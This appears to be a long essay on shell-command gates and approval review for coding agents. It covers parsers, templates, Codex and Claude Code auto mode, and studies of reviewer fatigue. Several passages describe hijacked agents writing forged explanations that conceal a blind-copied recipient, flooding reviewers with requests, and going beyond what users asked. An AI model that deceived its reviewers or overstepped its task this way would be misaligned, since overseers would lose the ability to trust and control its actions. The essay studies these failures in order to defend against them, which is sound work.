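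The useful kind of analysis for a gate is a sound one, which never misses an effect but may flag too much. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) explains the usual way to build one. Instead of exact values, the analyser tracks summaries, such as a pattern that covers every path a variable might hold. It then computes a set of possible effects that includes every actual effect. If it can't narrow the possibilities, it treats any effect as possible.

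Ana's line `cat "$HOME"/notes/*.txt` shows how this helps. An analyser can't predict the argument vector without knowing her variables and files. But if `cat` is the usual program, it only reads files, so the line deletes nothing whatever its arguments are. For `make test`, the same analyser would have to read everything that `make` might run or else assume that the command could do harm. A checker built on this analysis lets a command run only if it can prove that the command is harmless.

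The table compares this cautious checker with some others. A perfect checker would have "yes" in all three columns, but Rice's theorem shows that no such checker exists.

| Checker | Always reaches a decision | Stops every command that deletes *f* | Lets every other command run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | yes | yes | no |
| Allow everything | yes | no | yes |
| Run each command in an exact copy until it deletes *f* or finishes | no | yes | no |
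| Allow only commands it can prove harmless | yes | yes | no |

The cautious checker has the same entries as the one that refuses everything, but it can be far more useful, because the theorem sets no limit on the share of everyday commands it lets run. It will always refuse some harmless ones, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one for any such checker: a command that searches for the checker's proof that the command itself is harmless, and deletes *f* if it finds one. A checker that never errs can't produce that proof, so the command never deletes anything, but the checker still can't approve it. Improving the checker doesn't help, because one can build a similar command for the improved version.

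No developer needs to run that command. Pérez-Acle argues that a gatekeeper need not judge every program correctly, as long as it allows everything it is obliged to allow and nothing that it must refuse. If a cautious checker can analyse every command an agent needs, the impossibility of judging all programs correctly doesn't hinder the user. However, such a checker isn't a blocklist in the usual sense, since it refuses any command it can't prove anything about, or refers it to a reviewer.

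### A blocklist over a fixed set of programs

Defenders of blocklists also reply that an agent doesn't need access to every program. Suppose Ana gives an agent a container with only four programs: `ls`, which lists files, `cat`, which prints them, `wc`, which counts their words, and `rm`, which deletes them. The harness starts these programs without a shell. The first three only read files, so a single rule against `rm` stops every deletion. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a checker for all programs, and someone can examine four programs one at a time.

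The reply is correct, but over a fixed set of programs, a blocklist has the same effect as an allowlist. Blocking one program out of four is the same as allowing the other three. If somebody adds a fifth program, the blocklist lets it run and the allowlist doesn't. For this reason, the manual for `sudo`, which lets users run commands with an administrator's rights, warns against subtracting commands from a general permission. Ana's blocklist is complete only while several things stay as they were when she checked it.

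| What must stay fixed | An ordinary change that can make the list incomplete |
|---|---|
| The set of programs that the agent can start | The agent installs a package or writes a script |
| What each program and its options do | An update adds an option that deletes files |
| The instructions that programs take from other files | Someone edits a configuration file |
| The way a request becomes an argument vector | The harness starts using a shell, or someone changes where it looks for programs |
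| The effect that the list is meant to prevent | Ana decides that emptying a file is as bad as deleting it |

The last two can interact. If the harness used a shell, the agent could redirect the output of `cat` into an existing file and overwrite its contents. The rule against `rm` would still keep the agent from deleting the file, but Ana would lose her notes.

A fixed set of tools must also exclude interpreters, which are programs such as Python or the shell that run code given to them as input. Franco and Gershenson show that a list of approved tools offers little protection once it includes an interpreter. The agent can request only approved programs and still pass a harmful program to the interpreter as data, so there is no limit on what it can do with the tools on the list.

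A complete blocklist is realistic for an agent with a narrow job, such as reading log files and counting errors, because the set of programs it runs can stay fixed. A coding agent changes a program and then runs it to test the change. Those tests load code that didn't exist when the blocklist was written, so the set of programs can't stay fixed unless the operating system limits what that code can do while it runs.

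## The case for treating every unrecognised command as critical

A blocklist lets a command run if no rule covers it. The alternative is to give such a command the highest level of review, "critical", so it cannot run until a reviewer has seen and approved all of it.

Without another check, the 53 dangerous commands that CARE missed would have run. If the gate instead allows only commands that it recognises completely, those 53 go to a reviewer, unless somebody has listed their form as safe. The gate then needs rules only for a limited number of safe commands, which a developer can check one at a time, instead of a rule for every dangerous command.

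Gaps in a list of safe commands are also easier to notice early than gaps in a blocklist, because the user gets an unnecessary question the first time the agent needs a missing command. A gap in a blocklist can go unnoticed until a harmful command gets through.

The gate can still fail dangerously if it classifies a harmful command as safe, or if a command on the list does more than the list's author thought.

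### From text to label

A command is unrecognised, or off-template, if the gate can't parse it completely or can't match it to a template. A template is a stored command form that the gate can recognise completely, with any variable parts limited to stated values. Ana might store `git status`, which reports what has changed in a project, and `cat notes/NAME`, where `NAME` must be `apples.txt` or `bread.txt`.

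Her gate could parse lines with a grammar of three rules:

- A word consists of the 26 English letters, digits, and the characters `.`, `_`, `/` and `-`.
- A command is one word, or several words with a single ordinary space between them.
- A line is one command, or several joined by `&&`, which makes the shell run the next command only if the previous one succeeded.

The gate then works through six steps.

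1. It parses the whole line. A quotation mark, dollar sign or star anywhere in the line makes the parse fail.
2. If the parse succeeds, it splits the line at each `&&`. If the parse fails, it keeps the line in one piece.
3. It compares every part with the templates, from the program's name to the last argument. One extra word prevents a match.
4. It gives the line the strictest result of any part. A part that matches a template may run, a part that matches none is critical, and a blocklist may forbid a part outright.
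5. It marks the line critical after any failure to parse or match, including a crash or timeout in the gate itself.
6. The harness shows the reviewer the whole line, even if only one part is unfamiliar, because an approval lets the whole line run.

The gate must not split a line that it can't parse, because it can't determine where the commands begin and end. For example, the shell treats `&&` inside quotation marks as ordinary text, so a gate that split the line there would check two commands that the shell would never run.

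### A strict reading to approve, a broad one to refuse

This grammar suits approval, but it is a poor tool for refusal. Suppose Ana has a deny rule for `rm`, and her agent writes a loop that deletes every text file in a folder:

`for f in *.txt; do rm "$f"; done`

The strict parser fails at the star, so the deny rule has no parsed command to match. The line is then classed as critical, and a reviewer might approve it, although Ana wanted to rule out `rm` altogether. A broad parser skips what it can't interpret and looks for anything that might be a command. It finds `rm`, so the harness can refuse the line.

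The broad parser is unfit for approving commands because it skips text. If it found two safe commands and skipped something between them, the gate would approve that text unchecked. Joshi concludes that one reading can't serve for both approval and refusal, because approval needs an exact reading and refusal must catch whatever might be dangerous. His own harness uses two, as agent-harness-rs does. The broad parser will sometimes refuse a harmless command, such as one that saves a change with a message mentioning `rm`, but a mistake by the strict parser can let through a command that deletes Ana's files.

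A single parser could in theory do both jobs if it worked like the cautious analysis Metere describes, but Ana's rule would then refuse every line the parser couldn't analyse, and none of those lines would reach a reviewer. This is because the analysis treats such a line as capable of anything, including a deletion. The gate needs two readings if it is to send some commands to a reviewer rather than run or refuse them.

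Joshi requires the strict reading to treat every character exactly as every supported shell would. This is hard because shells differ even on simple points. When a star matches no files, a POSIX shell leaves it in place, but zsh, the default shell on Macs, normally stops with an error. A grammar without stars avoids this difference.

In one of Joshi's worked cases, a harness let a short list of commands run without asking, to spare users some questions. It recognised them with a parser written only to find a command's name. The parser and the shell had different rules for which characters belonged to a word, so the parser could identify a line as a harmless command when the shell would run a different one. Joshi therefore wants a table of near misses to accompany every loosening of the grammar. The tester takes each approved form, inserts every control character and space-like character at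 every boundary between words, and confirms that none of the results runs without a question.

Crewroom, the harness he built, has such tables, with hundreds of strings for each approved form and over a thousand more for differences between shells. Even so, it failed the strict-reading rule when he checked it against his own list of 30 requirements. It met 11 and failed 14, and he left 5 untested. He publishes only the verdict for failures that involve the command checker. A single counterexample was enough for a failure, so the gap could be small or large.

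All this evidence comes from one builder, who wrote the requirements and scored his own unpublished application without a second rater. It suggests that an exact reading is hard to achieve even for someone who tests for it, but it can't show how often other harnesses fail to achieve one. The argument for two readings holds however often they fail, because it rests on what approval and refusal each require.

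### Codex's command rules

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a similar procedure. OpenAI's *Rules* describes the feature as experimental. Each rule pairs the opening strings of a command's argument vector with a decision to allow the command, prompt the user or forbid it. The pattern `["gh", "pr", "view"]` covers commands that display a proposed change on GitHub. It matches `gh pr view 7888`, but not a command with an option between `pr` and `view`, because the command must begin with those three strings in sequence. A rule can include examples that should and shouldn't match, which Codex checks when it loads the rule.

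If a script consists only of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`, Codex splits it and judges each command separately. It then applies the strictest decision to the whole script, so "forbid" overrides "prompt" and "prompt" overrides "allow". OpenAI gives the example of a line that joins `git add`, which a rule allows, to a command that deletes everything on the machine. The rule covers only `git add`, so Codex doesn't automatically allow the line.

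When a script contains a variable, a star, a redirection or a loop, Codex doesn't split it. It treats the shell and the full script as one command, so an allow rule for a program inside the script doesn't apply. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that the version of Codex current in November 2026 also split scripts only when their commands were made of plain words.

A Codex rule is looser than a template because it fixes only the start of a command, so a rule that allows `git add` allows it with any arguments. An allow rule skips the approval prompt and also lets the command run outside Codex's sandbox, which otherwise limits the files and network connections a command can reach. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes how the company uses such rules to let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, and to block certain dangerous ones or require approval for them.

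In Codex, the user's settings determine what happens to a command that matches no rule. Under the `untrusted` policy, the only commands Codex runs automatically are read-only ones known to be safe, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This comes close to treating every unrecognised command as critical. Under `on-request`, OpenAI explains, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. An unfamiliar command can therefore run without review if it stays inside the sandbox.

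An agent can parse commands carefully and still run unfamiliar ones without review. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, describes OpenCode, a coding agent that parses every command with a grammar library and uses the exact command text when it asks for approval. But OpenCode allows commands inside the project by default, and it has no list of dangerous commands and no risk classifier.

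### What a full display contains

A reviewer can approve all of a command only if the harness shows all of it. A full display has five parts.

| The harness shows | Reason |
|---|---|
| Its own reason for asking, before the model's explanation | A model can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command |
| The complete command, without truncation | The harmful part may come at the end |
| Hidden characters as codes | Some characters are invisible, and others change the direction in which text appears |
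| The working directory | `cat todo.txt` reads a different file in each folder |
| The raw string beside any parsed view | The shell receives the raw string, and the gate may have parsed it wrongly |

A no-break space (U+00A0), for example, looks like an ordinary space on screen, but the shell does not treat it as one.

Joshi recommends putting the harness's reason in a separate labelled row, showing hidden characters as codes, and scrolling to the end of the command. He tested the separate row and the codes in Crewroom, but his later self-assessment used a mode without approval requests, so it didn't cover either. He also describes a design in which users can refuse a command from a notification on a locked phone but can't approve one. This fits the requirement, since a notification seldom has room for a long command.

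### Three commands

Suppose Ana's agent is working in `/home/ana/shop`, and `git status` is on her list of templates. The agent first sends that command alone.

```
RECOGNISED: may run without review
Reason:     matches the template "git status"
Folder:     /home/ana/shop
Command:    git status
```

The harness records this and asks Ana nothing. But the gate has to check more than the text, because Git reads settings from the project and those settings can name programs for it to run. Joshi would let such a command run unasked only if it meets four conditions:

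- No option points Git to another folder or configuration.
- The line doesn't also change folder.
- The line doesn't first create Git's own storage files.
- Neither the current folder nor any folder above it holds a bare repository, which is a Git store without a working copy, or a link to a store that nobody has verified.

A line of exactly two words meets every condition except the last, which the gate must check by inspecting the folders. Even then, "read-only" is slightly inaccurate because, as Li notes, `git status` may update `.git/index`, a file Git uses to track the project's contents. Most users won't mind, but the template would be wrong for anyone who wants to prevent all file changes.

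Next the agent wants to check for changes and run the tests.

```
CRITICAL:   unrecognised
Reason:     part 2 matches no template
Folder:     /home/ana/shop
Command:    git status && npm test
Parsed as:  1. ["git", "status"]   matches a template
            2. ["npm", "test"]     no match
The agent's explanation: Check for changes and run the tests.
```

The gate can split this line exactly, and the stricter result applies to the whole line. Ana's agent will use `npm test` many times a day, so she may want to add it to her templates. That makes sense only if something else limits what the project's code can do. `npm` manages packages for JavaScript projects, and `npm test`, like `make test`, runs whatever the project's files specify. A template would check only the two words of the command, not the code it runs. Li's gate, ShellPlan, can admit `npm` commands, but its proof of safety excludes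 them because they run project code.

Finally, the agent wants to remove an old build.

```
CRITICAL:   unrecognised
Reason:     cannot parse the line from character 7, a quotation mark
            contains rm, which deletes files
Folder:     /home/ana/shop
Command:    rm -r "$BUILD_DIR"
Parsed as:  not parsed
The agent's explanation: Clear out the old build.
```

The command deletes a folder and everything in it, but which folder depends on the value of `BUILD_DIR`. If the value is `/home/ana/shop/build`, the command does what the agent's explanation suggests. If it is `/home/ana`, Ana loses her notes and everything else in her home directory. If it is empty, `rm` reports an error and deletes nothing. The strict parser can't approve the line, and the broad parser gives the reviewer the most important fact. If Ana had kept her deny rule for `rm`, the harness would have refused the line without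 asking.

The harness could also display the variable's current value, labelled "current" because it might change before the command runs. Whether an approval covers exactly what later runs is a separate problem. It would be simpler for the agent to write `rm -r build`. That line is still critical because no template matches it, but the reviewer can work out the target from the command and the folder.

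### When most critical commands are harmless

If a gate marks every unusual command as critical, its users may learn that commands marked critical are usually harmless. Joshi warns that if every redirection triggers an approval request, people learn to click yes. He also reports, from a single observation, that approval requests for harmless commands push people towards the mode with the fewest requests.

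Li measured how many harmless commands a strict grammar sends to review. ShellPlan parses a restricted part of the shell language, checks each program's arguments against a specification, and sends everything else to review.

| Read-only commands tested | Gate | Referred |
|---|---|---|
| 161 from a benchmark | ShellPlan | 12 (7.5%) |
| The same 161 | Codex's checker | 37 (23.0%) |
| 564 steps from recorded agent runs | ShellPlan | 221 (39.2%) |

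The benchmark result shows that a strict gate need not refer every command. ShellPlan referred fewer than a third as many commands as Codex's checker, and it approved none of 316 other commands that did more than read. But Li designed both the gate and the test, and ShellPlan did much worse on commands that agents had actually written. These 564 steps came from 60 runs. In the 12 runs that used a harness called OpenHands, every command began by changing to the project folder with `cd`, and ShellPlan referred all 108 read-only steps.

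These rates determine how much a reviewer can learn from the label. Of the 10,000 commands that Liu and colleagues imagined, 100 are dangerous. Suppose the strict gate refers all 100. At the benchmark's rate, it also refers about 740 of the 9,900 harmless commands, so about one critical command in eight is dangerous. At the rate from the recorded runs, it refers about 3,900 harmless commands, and only one critical command in forty is dangerous. Both estimates overstate the share that is dangerous, because they apply rates for read-only commands to all harmless commands, and harmless commands that write files will match a template less often.

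Better coverage could considerably reduce the number of referrals. Two commands, `cd` and `nl`, which prints a file with line numbers, accounted for 198 of the 221. A specification for `nl` is easy to add. Handling `cd` is harder because changing folder changes which project a later `git status` reads, so Joshi won't let a version-control command run without referral on a line that contains `cd`. Li proposes that the gate track the current folder. Another of Joshi's options is to permit a redirection only if it discards output or copies one output channel to another. Each addition avoids some referrals, but it also makes the grammar larger and adds another way for the parser to interpret a command differently from the shell.

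The harness can also return an unrecognised line to the agent with the reason and ask for a simpler version before interrupting a person. Li ran harmless tasks on ten models with no reviewer present, so every referral amounted to a refusal. ShellPlan stopped at least one command in 54 runs, 40 of them on tasks that deliberately requested syntax it doesn't support. The agents still completed the task in 36 of those 54 runs, 27 of them by rewriting the command. Four smaller, weaker models did less well, completing 18 of 40 tasks, compared with 33 of 40 without a gate.

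Retries are less dangerous under this rule than with a blocklist, because each new version of a harmful command either matches a form that somebody has judged safe or goes to the reviewer. If the parser is exact and the templates are sound, retrying helps the agent only by giving it more chances to wear the reviewer down.

### Stating the reason or estimating the risk

Defenders of the rule can also reply that "critical" indicates how much review a command needs rather than predicting harm, and that the harness should give the reason separately. Ana can then see from "Critical: unrecognised" that the gate could not identify the command, and from "Critical: contains `rm`" that there is a specific danger to look for. If she sees only "critical" in both cases, she will reasonably begin to ignore it.

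The alternative is to grade commands by estimated risk. Codex has a feature called Auto-review that can send approval requests to a reviewer agent instead of the user. OpenAI describes four grades. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them, high-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the policy denies critical-risk actions. "Critical" here means too dangerous to run, but under the rule for unrecognised commands it means that nobody has checked the command yet. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the main targets of the review as sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security in a broad or lasting way, and causing damage that is hard to reverse.

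Grading unrecognised commands by risk saves the user's attention. A model can let `nl` through because it prints a file, and flag `rm -r` for review because it deletes a folder. If every unrecognised command is treated as critical, the user has to review both. In unattended work, where a harness would otherwise refuse every command it can't recognise, automatic grading may be the only way for the agent to finish.

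A grade of "low" is a guess about a command's effects and can be wrong, whereas "unrecognised" means only that the command matches no template, which is true unless the matching has a bug. *Sema Code* (2026) presents a harness that compares each part of a compound command with an allowlist and uses a language model to look for disguised commands. The paper acknowledges that this check misses dangers as often as the model does and adds the delay of a model call. CARE's model similarly released harmful commands that its scores had flagged.

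Auto-review limits this problem by blocking an action if the review fails or its answer can't be parsed, but this doesn't help when a review finishes and wrongly returns "low". If a low grade is enough to release an unrecognised command, the harness is again allowing commands by default, though with a better filter. A harness that keeps the stricter rule can still use the estimate to order the commands waiting for review, as long as none of them runs before it is reviewed.

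## Whether review supplies what the filter lacks

Sending every unrecognised command to a reviewer prevents harm only if the reviewer sees the real command, understands what it will do and stops it if it is harmful. The harness also has to run only what the reviewer approved. A developer who has stopped reading may approve a harmful command even if it is displayed accurately, and a command may change after a developer has read it carefully.

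Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that, as of April 2026, 15 of the 21 deployed agent systems they examined ask the user to approve actions while the agent works. The requests cover file writes, shell commands and calls to outside services, and a single task, such as reorganising a project's login code, can produce dozens. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that four of the five commercial agents they tried relied on frequent permission prompts at least some of the time.

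### Seeing the real command

In some designs, the reviewer reads a description that the agent wrote. If planted instructions have redirected the agent, they can also shape that description. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent blind-copies a stranger and describes everything about the email except that recipient. A reviewer who reads only the description has no reason to refuse.

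Their defence begins with a gateway, a program that runs on a separate machine, where the agent can't alter it. It receives the actual call and turns it into a standard record of the tool, its arguments and everything the call targets. Trusted code then builds the display from that record, and the agent's explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted. The gateway ties the approval to a digest of the record, a short code that changes if any detail changes, and runs only the stored record.

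Kodathala and colleagues tested the display on 609 pairs of a user's task and a planted instruction from AgentDojo, a benchmark for hijacked agents. Each time, the agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked. The approver was a program that compared the display with the task. The forged explanation succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the description and 3% of the time when trusted code built the display. The successes with the trusted display were all actions that the policy allowed without approval.

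The improvement depends on the approver reading the trusted part. A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen, so the rate stayed at 0.54 even with the trusted display. It fell to 0.05 when the explanation was absent.

Kodathala and colleagues also used 15 language models as approvers, giving them 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked suspicious. The models caught 30% of the harmful requests when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted display. They refused none of the harmless requests from the description, but 16% from the trusted display. Most of those refusals were an artefact of the test, because 88 of the 103 cited placeholder text that the researchers had put where a message or file would normally be. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

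The tests used simulated approvers, not people. The researchers assumed the rates at which these approvers overlooked details, and how a model reads a display does not show how a tired developer would read it. The tests establish only that a trusted display contains the information an approver needs to refuse a forged request.

### Understanding what the command will do

Even when a harness shows a shell command in full, with hidden characters made visible, the reviewer may not know what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and finds uninformative approval requests in 31 of them. One of its examples is `python3 setup.py`, which, like `npm test`, says little about the code it will run.

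The harness could also show the approver a command's effects. Wu and colleagues run the command in a sandbox and give the approver, a language model, a short report of what changed. In one case, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a supplied tool, which also overwrote a source file. In another, a database update also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews commands in place of the user, allowed both because they were exactly what the user had requested. The approver with the report blocked both, and the agent then finished each task safely in another way. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often such a report would help.

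Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how better information affects people's judgment of requests. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four displays and judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions. In a typical forbidden request, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but the agent built the file from data the user had said must not be sent out.

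| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers with the fullest information approved fewer than half as many forbidden requests as those with only a description. The evidence that organising the facts helped is weaker. After adjustment, reviewers did 7.9 percentage points better when the facts were organised, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests whether or not the facts were organised.

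Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests. The requests involved email, documents and purchasing, so reviewers might do better or worse with shell commands. Half of the requests were forbidden, so participants saw one every minute or so and had more reason to stay alert than a developer who might not see one for weeks.

Reviewers may not realise they have misunderstood something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A harness therefore can't rely on a reviewer's confidence to identify which approvals need a second look.

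### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97% and suggests that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since approving 93% of requests may be correct if 93% are harmless. Suppose 70 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 70 and approves 93%. A reviewer who refuses 70 at random also approves 93%, but stops only about five harmful requests and lets the other 65 run. If only 10 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

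Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse. But a plan gives a user much more to disagree with than a request to run the tests does, so the two rejection rates could differ even if users read both with equal care.

Planting a command known to be dangerous is more informative. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did not run anything harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

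The decline fits older research on warnings. Hossain and colleagues cite a field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar ones. They also cite a large study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt (2013), which found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design. Habituation is therefore a risk, but the size of the effect in one product isn't necessarily the same in products that display warnings differently.

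Anthropic's experiment has limits. The company sells the product that did better. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and less sense of what was normal. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case the fall from 17% to 5% overstates the effect of fatigue.

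Even so, reviewers who caught only about 14% of dangerous commands would add little to a filter. CARE missed about 24 of every 100 dangerous commands. If people reviewed those 24 and caught 13.6%, about 21 would still run. If auto mode reviewed them instead and caught 89%, about three would still run. Both estimates assume that the commands a filter misses are no harder to judge than the ones in Anthropic's experiment, which were chosen to be obvious.

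### Approving only what then runs

Software can enforce the third condition without relying on anyone's attention. If an approval covers only a session or a tool, the arguments can change before the action runs. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in eight approval mechanisms from agent frameworks. Three kept the approved action intact, one did so only partly, and four allowed a change after approval. Five would also run an approved action twice if someone restored an earlier state of the task.

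In simulations, attempts to change an action after approval always succeeded when the approval covered only the session, and never succeeded when the gateway tied the approval to the exact record. Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols, also verified that only approved actions run under the protocol. This proof assumes that the person decides from the trusted part of the display, so it covers the mechanism but not whether the person pays attention.

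Shell commands make it harder to fix the exact action. If Ana approves only the text of `rm -r "$BUILD_DIR"`, the variable can still change before the shell reads it. The gateway's record holds an argument vector with full paths, so she would approve this instead:

`["rm", "-r", "/home/ana/shop/build"]`

Even if the argument vector is fixed, the files a program reads can change, so the agent could edit a test file after Ana approves `npm test`. The harness could add digests of the project's files to the record and ask her again after any change. But the record would need to include every file the tests might load, and a coding agent changes such files all the time, so she would be asked often.

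Some harnesses also let one approval cover similar future actions, which saves time but can also carry a mistake over to later actions. In the simulations, a careless approver let a later misuse through at a rate of 0.30 without such standing approvals and 0.70 with them. For an approver that read the display but sometimes overlooked a changed recipient, standing approvals reduced the rate from 0.20 to zero, because the gateway did not extend them to new recipients.

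### How template coverage affects review

The reviewer gets a request for each command that doesn't match a template. If an agent runs *N* commands a day and templates cover a share *c* of them, that is *N* × (1 − *c*) requests a day. Suppose Ana's agent runs 200 commands a day, two of them are dangerous, and neither of those matches a template.

| | 60% coverage | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 80 | 10 |
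| Dangerous share of the requests | 1 in 40 | 1 in 5 |
| Review time at 33 seconds each | about 44 minutes | about 6 minutes |

Both levels are plausible because Li's strict gate came close to the lower level on read-only commands from recorded agent runs and to the higher level on a benchmark. The 33 seconds is roughly the median time with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study.

Higher coverage could improve review. Ana is more likely to spend half a minute on each request if there are only ten. A critical label is also more informative when one request in five is dangerous. At 60% coverage, the last 30 requests of the day come after the 50th, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% after that point.

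A hijacked agent can also deliberately flood a reviewer with requests until one is approved. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. These limits reduced flooding's success rate against the modelled human approver from 100% to between 45% and 60%.

However, one experiment suggests that reducing the number of requests isn't enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an assistant through 18 simulated actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. People who judged all 18 approved 40.3% of those seven. In another group, a model cleared eight harmless actions first, so people judged only ten, including the same seven. Their review was no better. They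 approved 46.1% of the seven, even though those actions now made up 70% of the requests instead of 39%.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, received about 11 requests each, and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan's sessions were too short to produce the fatigue that might set in after 50 requests. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and people may have approved it because they didn't mind. Cutting 80 requests to 10 might therefore still help, but these results are a reason not to assume it would.

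Coverage helps only if the templates are sound. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Such a rule reduces approval requests by letting dangerous commands run without review. Confinement can reduce requests without this danger if it limits the harm an unreviewed command can do.

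### People and model judges

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. But in August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, so the approval prompts described earlier became opt-in. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

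Auto mode first allows some actions by rule, such as reading files and editing them inside the project. A model reviews shell commands that no narrow allow rule covers. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad command, and tool output because it may contain planted instructions. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness returns decisions to the user.

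On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, this process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, so adding the second look reduces interruptions but increases misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

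A person may know things the model can't find in the conversation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists context, preferences and expertise among the things people bring to oversight. Ana, for example, knows her untracked files include a month of notes, even if she never told the agent. Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model can't supply this information, and that an attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that judges it. But Ana's knowledge protects her files only if she reads the request, and the experiments with people give little reason to assume she will.

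Fatigue doesn't affect a model judge. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's block rate stayed the same however long the session was. When Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 models the same questions three times, each model's answers agreed on at least 91% of the items. But a consistent judge that wrongly accepts a command will probably accept it again, for every user who relies on that judge, whereas two people may make different mistakes.

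The model is also faster than human reviewers. Wu and colleagues' judge took a median of 3.2 seconds per approval and cost about two cents per task. People in Hossain and colleagues' study took between 16 and 39 seconds per request, and an interrupted developer also has to find their place again.

Anthropic also has evidence from real use, though it is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action closely, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

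Using both reviewers isn't automatically safer, because the order matters. In Yan's second group, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions, and people then approved nearly half of them. If the model's decision had been final, none of the seven would have run, but three actions that the task required would also have been blocked. Letting a person overrule the model allows useful actions that it wrongly blocked, but also some dangerous ones. If both had to approve, a dangerous command would run only if both allowed it, but a mistaken refusal by either would stop useful work.

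### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Supporters of strict review can say that people do badly because they get too many requests and the requests are poorly displayed, and that better templates and displays would fix both problems. A sceptic can reply that people approve whatever looks routine, however few requests they get. Anthropic's experiment didn't use a better display or a smaller workload, Hossain and colleagues made half of their requests harmful, and Yan's participants weren't developers.

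A decisive experiment would follow developers on their own projects for several weeks. It would randomly assign each developer to one of four groups, combining either about 80 or about 10 requests a day with either an ordinary prompt or a trusted display that includes the command's effects. At a random time after the first week, each developer would get one planted request for a dangerous command that can't run. Each would get only one because a developer who spots the first will watch for the next.

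Each developer should also get a harmless counterpart to the planted request. The pair could follow *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which keeps the operation the same and changes only whether the user has authorised it. A reviewer who always approves or always refuses would then get half the cases wrong. A model judge would review the same requests for comparison.

The experiment would need about 80 developers in each group, roughly 330 in all, to have an 80% chance of telling a catch rate of 20% from one of 40%. If the developers with ten requests and the better display caught most of the planted commands, human review could supply much of what a filter lacks, provided the templates reach that coverage safely. If they still missed four in five, better templates would mainly save time, and protection would have to come from a model judge or from limits that apply no matter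 who approves the command.

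## The case for running only programs and arguments fixed in advance

People review commands badly when requests interrupt their work all day. An administrator can instead review commands before the agent starts and store a list of the complete commands it may run. The agent picks from this list rather than writing its own commands, so the gate has no shell text to parse incorrectly and nobody has to approve commands while the agent waits.

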